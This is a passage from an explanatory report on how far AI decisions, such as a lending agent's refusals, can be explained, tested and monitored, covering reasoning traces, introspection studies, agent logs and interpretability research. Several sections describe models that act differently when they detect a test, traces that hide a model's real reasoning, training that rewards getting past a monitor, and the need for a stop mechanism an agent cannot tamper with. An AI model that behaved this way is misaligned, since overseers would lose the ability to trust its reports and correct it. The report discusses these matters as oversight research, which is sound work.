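This measure suits loan decisions poorly. They often have no agreed correct answer to use in selecting the traces, and they may be easy enough to make without a trace. A bank could use the scores to check that its staff can follow an agent's planning, but it would need another test for the reasons behind a refusal.

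### Training choices that could end readable traces

Korbak and colleagues call readable traces a fragile opportunity, because they depend on how developers currently build and train models.

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning trace can therefore contain whatever helps, including things a polished answer would leave out. But this training doesn't specifically reward readable English, so with much more of it, traces could drift away from ordinary language.

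The opposite policy, rewarding the trace itself, is also risky. Training a model to produce traces that are shorter, more orderly or free of offensive content could make them look better but reflect the model's decisions less accurately. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good can affect the trace in the same way, because the same parameters produce both.

Researchers are working on models that carry out long reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Such a model might solve hard problems without writing a trace of its intermediate steps.

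Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor traces, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account when they decide what to train and release. They do not want developers to promise to preserve traces in all circumstances, since some forms of training on the trace might make models safer.

They also decline to recommend that companies show users full traces. Publishing traces would let outsiders report problems, but it would give companies a commercial and legal motive to make the traces look respectable. A regulator who required banks to send applicants the trace would face the same problem, because the requirement could make the trace less useful to applicants.

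### Asking a model about its internal state

Developers could partly avoid these problems if a model could report directly on what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this ability by putting a known concept into a model's internal state and asking the model whether it detected anything.

Lindsey found the pattern for "all caps", for instance, by recording Claude Opus 4.1's internal state as it read text in capital letters and subtracting its state on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's state during an unrelated conversation. The model wrote that it had noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

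Lindsey requires a model's report on its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words, and it must have represented the state internally as its own before describing it. The last condition is the hardest to show, and the evidence for it is indirect.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that false alarms were close to zero. Lindsey writes that the models still usually fail, and that they may invent further details in their reports, such as how the thought "felt".

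In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's state just before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state. But Lindsey had chosen the word both times, so a model's report can draw on its internal state and still give a false account of what happened.

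Other researchers have found similar abilities in openly available models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model by default denied detecting an injected concept, but the probabilities it assigned to its possible replies showed that it had detected it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes later work in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. A more sceptical study, also discussed in *Latent Introspection*, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a matching change to the text they had read, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual.

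*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tests something closer to explaining a loan decision than noticing a planted concept is. Researchers trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the features of each option when making choices. The models then stated the weights they were using, and these correlated with the weights that guided their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports improved the match. The original models' reports barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were not just making an informed guess.

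*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which a model learns to choose on behalf of invented characters, and defines faithfulness as

correlation(weights implied by the model's choices, weights the model states)

The definition ignores whether the model learned the preferences its trainers intended. It compares what the model says with how it decides, which is the right comparison for a lender too. If a bank told a model to give income the most weight, and the model repeats that instruction when asked, the statement is faithful only if its decisions give income the most weight. The method works best when a weighted sum describes the decisions well, but in that case a scorecard could replace the model.

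### Fluent reasons and NIST's principles

A fluent justification from a language model will usually satisfy NIST's "meaningful" principle but may fail its "explanation accuracy" principle. Before language models, an organisation often had to analyse its system to write any explanation, but now it can produce a convincing one without learning anything about how the system decided.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that governance frameworks took shape around systems built for a single task. Analysts could vary the defined inputs of those systems and see which ones mattered. Relins and Birks write that general-purpose models instead offer fluent rationalisations that supply "only the appearance of explanation".

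Relins and Birks somewhat overstate their case. The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment improved predictions, so they contained real information, and a bank can vary the inputs to a language model too. But Relins and Birks are right about an auditor who has only a sample of clear, well-written refusal letters.

To meet the accuracy principle, the bank would have to check, on applications like those it receives, how the model's stated reasons compare with the factors that change its decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between identical runs, so the bank would also have to repeat the comparison.

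## The case for relying on testing, monitoring and records

A bank that cannot explain how its AI lending agent reaches a decision can still measure how often the agent is wrong, monitor it in use and keep a record of its actions. The argument for overseeing AI without explanations is that this evidence is more useful than an explanation nobody can verify.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

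People who make this case usually compare AI to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs helped patients was enough to justify using them.

Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials proved this theory false. Many researchers expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but one trial in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped early because those who took the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death.

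Applied to AI, the argument is that hospitals should choose the most accurate system even if nobody can explain it, because a less accurate system that people can understand would miss more diagnoses. Doctors' judgement can be just as hard to explain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses may not know exactly what guided the choice, and may later give a tidy reason that is not the real one.

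The argument has demanding conditions. Regulators would approve each system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Developers would test it on data from varied settings, then run a trial comparing patient outcomes with those under existing care. Hospitals would keep checking it in use. A bank that only measured its system's accuracy on its own past loans would fall well short of these conditions.

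A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the task has to be specific. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right for patients who would get that care, but using it to decide who needed the care would have been dangerous. Regulators could approve the first use and forbid the second. But a test against hospital records would have scored the network higher for this pattern, so the danger became visible only once someone noticed the pattern, which suggests that understanding a model can show people what to test.

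Others in medicine take a middle position. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI.

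The comparison with drug trials is weaker for loans. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a supplier can update a language model. A trial also follows everyone who takes part, but a bank finds out only whether the people it approved repay. It cannot count how many of the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of those it would normally refuse. This makes wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants, the hardest to measure.

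### General-purpose AI in policing

Relins and Birks argue that explanation fails as a safeguard for general-purpose AI in policing, and they have almost as little confidence in current testing. They start with earlier police tools, such as programs that estimate the risk of reoffending. To train one, a developer has to define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. This also shows how accurate the tool is, whether it makes more errors for some ethnic groups, and which inputs drive its predictions.

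A police force can give a language model a new task just by writing a prompt, but the results can be hard to check. An incident summary, for example, has no single correct version, and it can mislead by omitting one fact even if every sentence in it is true. A force that rents the model cannot inspect its internals, and the model's own justification may be as wrong as the summary.

Relins and Birks do not think human review solves the problem. To find an omission in the summary of a long case file, an officer has to read the file, which is the work the force hoped to avoid. They also doubt that forces can reserve extra scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses, because a routine summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

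They make four recommendations:

- Official guidance should state which of its rules apply to purpose-built AI and which to general-purpose AI.
- Forces should prefer a purpose-built tool where one is feasible, and document why if they choose a general-purpose model instead.
- Police should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have suitable tests and findings for the policing tasks involved.
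- An independent regulator should develop that evidence, publish its methods and decide when it is sufficient. It should also be able to require new tests after a model changes, because approval of one version says nothing about the next.

Relins and Birks would therefore rely on testing, but only once much better tests exist. Their argument is strongest for open-ended text. If a language model only answers "approve" or "refuse", a bank can already compare its decisions across groups, as in the experiment on religion and loans.

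They would also treat a whole system as general-purpose if a language model performs any step in it, such as supplying the figures for a scorecard. This rule seems too strict when the model only copies an income figure from a bank statement, because the figure has a correct value and the bank can measure how often the model copies it correctly. The rule makes more sense when the model also supplies a judgement.

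### Reconstructing an agent's actions and understanding them

Recent international guidance on agents separates two properties that good records should have. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Legibility means that people can understand its plans, tool choices and intermediate steps. A log of 400 database queries might let an engineer reconstruct every action but be unintelligible to a loan officer.

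The guidance divides the work between the company that develops the agent, the organisation that deploys it and whoever coordinates several agents.

| Who is responsible | Auditability | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Log inputs, tool calls, results and written reasoning, including plans the agent rejected | Build displays that connect plans, tools and results in a form reviewers can follow |
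| The deployer, such as a bank | Protect the logs from tampering and use them to raise alerts | Decide which decisions the system should flag to users as they happen |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep a coherent record across all of them | Follow common conventions for how agents account for their actions |

The guidance also calls for logs that show how the information an agent retrieved influenced its decisions. An ordinary log can't show this, because it records only the agent's actions and the agent's own account of them, which may be unfaithful. The bank has to run the agent again without a tax return to find out whether the return affected the decision.

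### One refusal in an explanation packet

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, proposes a format called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It keeps an explanation together with the evidence and context behind it, and includes checks on whether the explanation is reliable. The paper's example is an agent that books flights, but the format would also suit a lending agent.

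In an invented case, a carpenter applies for a £12,000 loan. The agent has to check six months of bank statements and confirm the carpenter's employer. It recommends refusal, and the bank assembles this packet:

| Part of the packet | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent requested the statements, searched a company register, found that the employer had closed, wrote that it could not confirm employment, and recommended refusal |
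| Evidence and context | The application form; the four months of statements that the bank's system returned; the search term; the register entry, which is for another company with a similar name; the agent's notes after each step |
| Checks | Keeping track of the task: failed, because the notes mention six months of statements. Recovering from errors: failed, because the agent missed the different company name. Replay: 14 of 20 repeat runs on the same documents also ended in refusal |

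A loan officer can find both mistakes in a few minutes. The bank can then supply the right register entry and the missing statements, and run the agent again. If most of the new runs end in approval, the bank can correct one mistake at a time to find out which mattered. The replay also shows that chance played a part, since the agent recommended approval in six of the 20 runs on identical documents.

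The packet does not show why the language model gave more weight to the register entry than to four months of regular wages.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) offers a more exact way to find gaps in an agent's evidence. For each requirement *r* at each step *t*, it assigns three marks, each either "open" or "satisfied":

- The behaviour mark, β(r), shows whether the agent's next relevant action treats the requirement as met.
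- The internal evidence mark, ε_int(r), shows whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support this.
- The external evidence mark, ε_ext(r), shows whether results from outside the agent support it.

An analyst can mark something as satisfied only by citing a supporting log entry. In the carpenter's case, the requirement is to check six months of statements. The agent moved on to the company register, so β is satisfied. Its notes mention six months, so ε_int is satisfied too. But only four months of statements arrived, so ε_ext is open. The analyst can locate the mistake from this mismatch without knowing what happened inside the network.

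### Comparing attribution with traces

Chaduvula and colleagues also compared feature attribution with the analysis of agents' logs. They began with an ordinary task, sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT, and checked whether the ranking of influential words stayed stable when they altered the adverts slightly. This check does not show whether the ranking is faithful to the model. The ranking was fairly stable for a simple statistical model, with a correlation of 0.86, and less so for a small neural network, at 0.61.

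They then collected logs from two agents built on OpenAI models from 2025. One agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, and the other attempted 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 checked each log for violations of six rules, such as keeping track of the task's current state or choosing a suitable tool. It was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

On the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where it lost track and 73.5% of the others. An agent that loses track might, for example, keep following a restriction that no longer applies, and the mistake might only become visible several steps later.

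These figures come from very few runs. The percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The true difference could be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points, by a rough calculation. Testing six rules also makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

The web tasks provide even weaker evidence. GPT-5 found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Even if tool choice had no bearing on success, GPT-5 would find no poor choice in either successful run about 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52).

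Agents sometimes broke rules and still succeeded. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that many of these errors were minor or that the agent recovered from them. A reviewer who treated every flag as a serious fault would reject many successful runs.

The team reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one per rule, and trained a simple formula to predict success from them. They then used SHAP, an attribution method, to measure how much each mark contributed to the prediction. This identified the rules that mattered most across all the runs, but not where a particular run had gone wrong.

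This comparison was unfair to SHAP, since nobody could locate a faulty step from six marks that contain no information about steps. The team also did not test whether attribution could explain an agent's individual choices. The experiment does support keeping the full log, because a summary discards the order of events. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlations, that an AI judge's labels are subjective, and that the method depends on complete logs. They did not correct the suspected mistakes and rerun the agents, which would have given better evidence of what caused the failures.

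### Singapore's framework and NIST's plans

In January 2026 Singapore launched what Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes as the first governance framework specifically for AI agents. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. Explanation is not one of the four. Organisations can choose whether to follow the framework, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Version 1.5 of the text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out in May. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.)

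The framework calls for checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A loan refusal would probably count as high-stakes, and a loan officer could review it using something like the carpenter's packet, without knowing what the network had computed. The framework also calls for tests after deployment to check that the agent still works as expected.

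NIST's risk framework already recommends that organisations set minimum levels of performance and decide explicitly whether a system is fit to deploy. In 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre is examining how identification, authentication and authorisation should apply to them. This matters for tracing, because if five agents share one account, the log may not show which of them requested a tax return.

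When NIST asked for advice on agent security, OpenAI replied that an incident might result from the order and combination of tool calls rather than from any single failure. Logs should therefore preserve the whole sequence, including steps that look harmless. NIST's work would help investigators establish which agent did what, and on whose authority, but not how the agent reached its decision.

### What tests can miss

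Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. If a bank checks *n* randomly chosen applications and finds no serious errors, a standard rule of thumb gives, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ about 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests with no serious errors, the error rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 in 100,000 applications. This limit holds only if future applications resemble the tested ones, which they may not in a recession. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written program code passed automatic tests but was often unfit for use.

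A bank can reduce this risk by introducing an agent gradually. It might start with small loans and require a loan officer's approval, then give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. It also needs a way to stop the agent that the agent cannot interfere with. These measures limit the damage, although some applicants will still encounter errors before the bank finds them.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Gurnee and colleagues' work suggests. A bank that tests its agent on obviously invented applicants might therefore see it behave better than it does with real ones. The bank can make its tests more realistic by using past applications, and compare the results with the agent's behaviour in live use. Neither step would reveal misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Research on network internals might help detect it earlier, so testing does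 not replace that research.

### Logs that nobody reads

A complete log is useless if nobody looks at it. An agent that takes 40 steps on each of 2,000 applications a day would produce 80,000 log entries. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 222 hours, or the full working day of about 28 people.

Banks can use another AI system to pick out suspicious runs, as Chaduvula and colleagues did with GPT-5. Because banks cannot explain that system either, they have to check it too, for example by having people read a random sample of logs and count the problems it missed.

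Asking people to approve more actions can weaken oversight. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both warned NIST about approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without checking them. A bank may get better scrutiny if it asks staff to approve only refusals and unusual cases, and gives them time to read the evidence.

### What an applicant can do with a test result

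If a bank tells a refused applicant only that its model is right 95% of the time, the applicant doesn't know whether their refusal was an error and has nothing specific to contest. European data protection law and US lending law both require reasons for the individual decision, however well the model performs in tests.

Good records can help the bank find those reasons. In the carpenter's case, the packet shows the mix-up between companies, and further runs can test whether it affected the recommendation. This works less well when the records contain no obvious mistake and the refusal depends on how the model weighed accurate information.

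The bank could also offer a fresh decision by a loan officer who has not seen the agent's recommendation. The officer could give reasons, and the cost would be manageable if only a minority of applicants asked for a review. But those reasons would explain the officer's decision, and the bank would still have to explain the original refusal.

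## Whether understanding has kept up as models have grown

A bank would have less need to fall back on tests and records if researchers were getting better every year at explaining the newest models. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare models of different sizes or generations, or tasks of different lengths. Only a small part of the research on explanation does this.

AI systems have changed quickly. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as much as METR's tasks can reliably measure. The length increased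 about 270-fold in three years.

### Two studies from 2023

There was once good reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons has less need to use the same neuron for several concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

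Online workers saw example pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and others that barely activated it. A unit is a neuron, or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. The workers then chose which of two new pictures would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

With real photographs as examples, the workers were correct about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither more parameters nor more training pictures helped. The two newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

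Even the 80% accuracy overstated how well the workers understood the units, because the new pictures were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, the workers' accuracy dropped sharply. The workers could tell what activated a unit most strongly but had a poor idea of how it behaved otherwise.

Later in 2023, researchers took up the question for language models. Earlier research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, had used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many.

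One study examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four letters, while the full model did so 68% of the time. The larger model therefore had a mechanism for researchers to explain, which the smaller one apparently lacked.

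The methods still worked on the larger network. Of its roughly 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the team copied the values of those 45 components from one question into another, the model's answer largely changed to match the first question's.

Working out what the components computed was harder. Some seemed to pick out "the *n*th item in a list", but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation only partly predicted the components' behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues also did not study the more interesting half of the task, how the model identified the right answer.

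Both studies are now dated, since the image networks were tiny by current standards and researchers have mostly moved on from single units to the features that sparse autoencoders find. The older result is still evidence against the hope that networks automatically become more readable as they grow.

Research on language models has advanced since then. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". They would have been easy to miss in a ranking by how active each feature was, where they came only 97th and 70th. The team admits that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

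A year later, researchers could use attribution graphs to trace how such features lead from question to answer, as in the Dallas example. *ADAG* (2026) describes separate research that found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from a different developer. If mechanisms recur like this, researchers will not have to start again with every new model. A question about state capitals is weak evidence that they do, but nobody could have made the comparison in 2023.

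### More features and a stubborn remainder

Researchers can now extract far more features than before. In 2023 Anthropic's team had applied sparse autoencoders only to a single-layer network. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text.

| Features in the autoencoder | Dead features | Features left |
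|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

An autoencoder 32 times as large gave about 11 times as many working features. The usual figure of more than 30 million features for this model includes the dead ones. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, the working features cover about 1% of them, compared with 3% when dead features are counted.

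Better training prevented much of this waste. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4 with only 7% of its features dead.

They also measured how the unexplained part shrinks as autoencoders grow. With 32 features active at a time, their fitted formula for GPT-4 works out at roughly

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

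where *n* is the number of features. An error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the model's average internal state. A million features leave an error of about 0.36, and 16 million leave about 0.30. Halving the second term takes about 70 times as many features, and the first term never shrinks, however large the autoencoder. Allowing more features to be active at once lowers it, at the price of a longer description.

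Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, the most direct test of whether understanding has kept up. Larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. By this measure, bigger models are harder to describe, and researchers have to do more work to understand them equally well.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the remaining error into two parts. A weighted sum of the model's original state could predict the first part, which shrank as autoencoders grew. The second part stayed roughly constant across autoencoders of very different sizes in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models. This suggests that the error isn't only rare concepts that an autoencoder could learn with more time and computing power. When they trained new autoencoders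 on the second part, the resulting features were less readable.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. An autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal states by adding up straight directions, but the states may lie on a curved surface, like a globe's. Flat tiles can cover a globe more and more closely, but some gap remains when there are only a few tiles for each place.

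Zaher and colleagues fitted separate formulas to 844 autoencoders from all 68 layers of the two Gemma models, and found that the shape of a layer's states helped predict how much it gained from extra features. In experiments on artificial data, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell, and curvature how much error remained at the largest size. They could estimate the final error floor at only a few layers of the real models, so the "wall" is less certain than the finding that layers differ.

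Any such limit applies to this kind of autoencoder, and other tools may avoid it. Engels and colleagues reduced the persistent part of the error by using information from autoencoders on earlier layers. Training autoencoders on a single field also helps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that these explained about 15–20% more of the variation in Gemma's internal states than general-purpose ones did. A bank might therefore learn more from an autoencoder trained on loan files, but it would learn nothing from it about how the model writes poetry or computer code.

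### How many answers researchers can trace

Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs covered a quarter of prompts, a share they describe as difficult to quantify. This is the only estimate of the method's coverage, and because it applies only to Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is not enough to identify a trend.

It does give some idea of what longer tasks do to coverage. Suppose five choices decided the outcome of an agent's work, and each had a one-in-four chance of being traceable, independently of the others. All five would be traceable in

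0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

of runs. Real choices are not independent, and some will be easier to trace than others. But coverage of single words would have to rise a great deal before anyone could explain an agent's afternoon of work.

However, in one experiment, Anthropic's concept swaps with the Jacobian lens worked more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (70% of trials) than on the smaller Haiku 4.5 (54%). Larger models may represent some intermediate steps more cleanly. But the experiment covered only one kind of question and one family of models, and the failures could come from the lens rather than the smaller model.

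### Whether reasoning traces get easier to monitor

Because nobody can yet check a trace directly for faithfulness, many researchers now measure monitorability instead, meaning how well an observer who reads the trace can detect something about the model's behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score that multiplies two success rates:

monitorability = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of harmless cases it clears

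A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. Tossing a coin would score 0.25.

The score comes from tests by Guan and colleagues, which OpenAI published in late 2025. One group of tests changes something in a model's input, checks whether its behaviour changes, and then checks whether a monitor could have worked out the effect from the trace. Another group uses problems with a known, limited set of possible solutions. Other teams can run the same tests, so they can now compare models on equal terms.

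*Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed models through training on correct answers and found that monitorability improved in some cases but not all, depending on the training data. Two models of the same size and age could therefore differ in monitorability for reasons unrelated to their capability.

Comparisons between models in the same family are rare. Emmons and colleagues reported coverage scores of 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.9% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and legibility scores over 99.8% for both. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear, and the team considered the gaps between models mostly negligible.

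At the frontier, the latest news is worse: OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased.

Changing a model's design could matter more than making it bigger. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts and refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing piece by piece, which might make less of its reasoning visible. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found the model about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma on the same tests. But DiffusionGemma wrote out less reasoning, and the researchers suspect that some of what it does is not visible. They also note that it worked through many blocks in sequence on these tests, so it still reasoned largely the way ordinary models do.

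Developers may also be able to repair the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with three models whose traces had become less informative, the kind of damage that can follow when training shortens traces or rewards a model for getting past a monitor. They then added a stage of training that rewards

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the trace − uncertainty after reading it

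This restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved models that nobody had damaged, and made unsafe behaviour easier to predict.

That is encouraging, because it means a more capable model need not have a less useful trace. But the trace may still not be faithful, since it can be informative about the output just by containing the answer in advance, without the real reason for it. Anwar and colleagues did find more reasoning that affected the output, which suggests their models were doing more than stating the answer early.

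### AI systems that explain other AI systems

People cannot label millions of features by hand. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet with human workers would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 11.7 million working features from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $42 million, and researchers would have to pay again for the next model.

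The best argument that understanding could keep pace is that, if AI systems do the explaining, whatever makes new models harder to explain might also improve the explanations they produce. Templeton and colleagues offer some evidence of this. They had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, and observed that the models then available could rate such matches more accurately than earlier ones.

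AI systems have since taken over parts of the experiments too. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model reads a prompt such as the one about Dallas and writes four or five variations with the same structure but different places. The features' responses to these variations help show what the features represent. The study applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, with about 2.5 million features.

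*ADAG* automates the whole process of tracing the features behind an answer, sorting them into 64 groups, and describing what activates each group and how it affects the output. Researchers had previously interpreted graphs of such features by hand, one at a time, whereas *ADAG* processed a whole set of questions about capitals.

The number of explanations has therefore clearly grown, but it is harder to judge whether their quality has improved. *ADAG* compared the scores of AI-written and human-written descriptions, but it used the best of 20 attempts by the AI. People would also score higher if they could submit 20 descriptions and keep the best.

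The scores can mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score because it never missed a case where the feature was active. If only 10 of every 100 uses of "stop" activated the feature, the label would be right about those 10 and wrong about the other 90.

Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. Labels could therefore seem accurate even as they become less so. Checking for false alarms would reveal this, but in 2024, when GPT-4 had to do the checking, it was extremely expensive.

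None of this would matter much if people could rely on the AI system that writes the labels, but nobody can fully explain how that system works either. Researchers could still test its reliability on networks where they had planted a mechanism themselves. A chemist can likewise trust a measuring instrument without knowing its circuitry, provided that it gives the right reading on samples of known composition.

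The comparison becomes unreliable when the test networks no longer resemble the models people want to explain. An explainer that does well on small networks with planted mechanisms may still fail on a leading model, where nobody knows the correct explanation. If one model writes the descriptions and a closely related model scores them, both may make the same errors. People can check a random sample of the descriptions, but only for concepts they can recognise. A model that is better than any person at some task may rely on distinctions that nobody has named.

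### What would settle the question

There is no agreed measure of understanding, and conclusions about progress can depend on which one is used. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's internal state at one layer with their autoencoder's approximation of it. Compared with deleting the state altogether, the approximation preserved 98.2% of the model's ability to predict text. But the altered model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The work seems nearly finished by the first measure, even though by the second the autoencoder's description still seems to lack most of what makes GPT-4 good.

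Researchers clearly know more about how large language models work internally than they did in 2023. They cannot say whether the share of a model's workings they can explain has grown, because nobody has measured that share in the same way on successive models. It would therefore be wrong to claim that understanding as a whole has fallen behind, or that it is catching up.

Researchers could test whether larger models are harder to explain by applying the same tools to several sizes of one model. They could test whether research is keeping up by applying each year's best tools to that year's leading model. Research could keep up even if larger models are harder to explain, provided the tools improve fast enough.

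In both cases, someone independent should choose the outputs at random, so that the successes don't select themselves. The researchers would write down their explanation first, and others would then alter the parts of the network that it describes. The result would be

coverage = outputs whose explanation correctly predicted the effects ÷ all outputs sampled

The sample should cover decisions from long agent runs as well as single answers, and the results should include how much human work and computing power each explanation took. Someone would also have to set the difficulty of the predictions in advance, since a vague prediction such as "the answer will change" is easier to get right.

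Such a study would need a large sample, because telling 25% coverage from 30% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,250 outputs from each model. Interpreting a single circuit by hand took about a day even in OpenAI's small readable networks, so a study of this size would have to rely on automated explanation. Researchers would first need to establish how often the automated explainers are wrong. They would also need the cooperation of developers, who control access to the internals of most leading models.

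## Whether a short explanation can be fully faithful

A one-page scorecard gives a full account of every decision it produces. Suzuki and Wang's theorem, published in May 2026, shows that this is not always possible for more complex tasks. Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot have all four of these properties:

- The task is complex, so the right outputs are hard to describe even for someone who has the inputs.
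- The system performs well.
- People can read the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

### The inequality

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Suzuki and Wang use a version in which the program is given the input, which doesn't count toward the program's length, and has to produce only the output.

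The measure of performance is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the system gave to the right output, so lower is better. A base-2 logarithm converts perplexity to bits. If the system gave the right output a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the log perplexity is 3 bits.

An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A model's source code and parameters meet this definition, although nobody could read them all. The definition covers what the system does but not why, so "refuse with probability 93%, approve with probability 7%" would be a completely faithful explanation for one applicant if the figures were exact.

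Readability has no agreed measure, so Suzuki and Wang use length instead, on the grounds that people cannot read an extremely long explanation. Their result, with averages taken over the task, is

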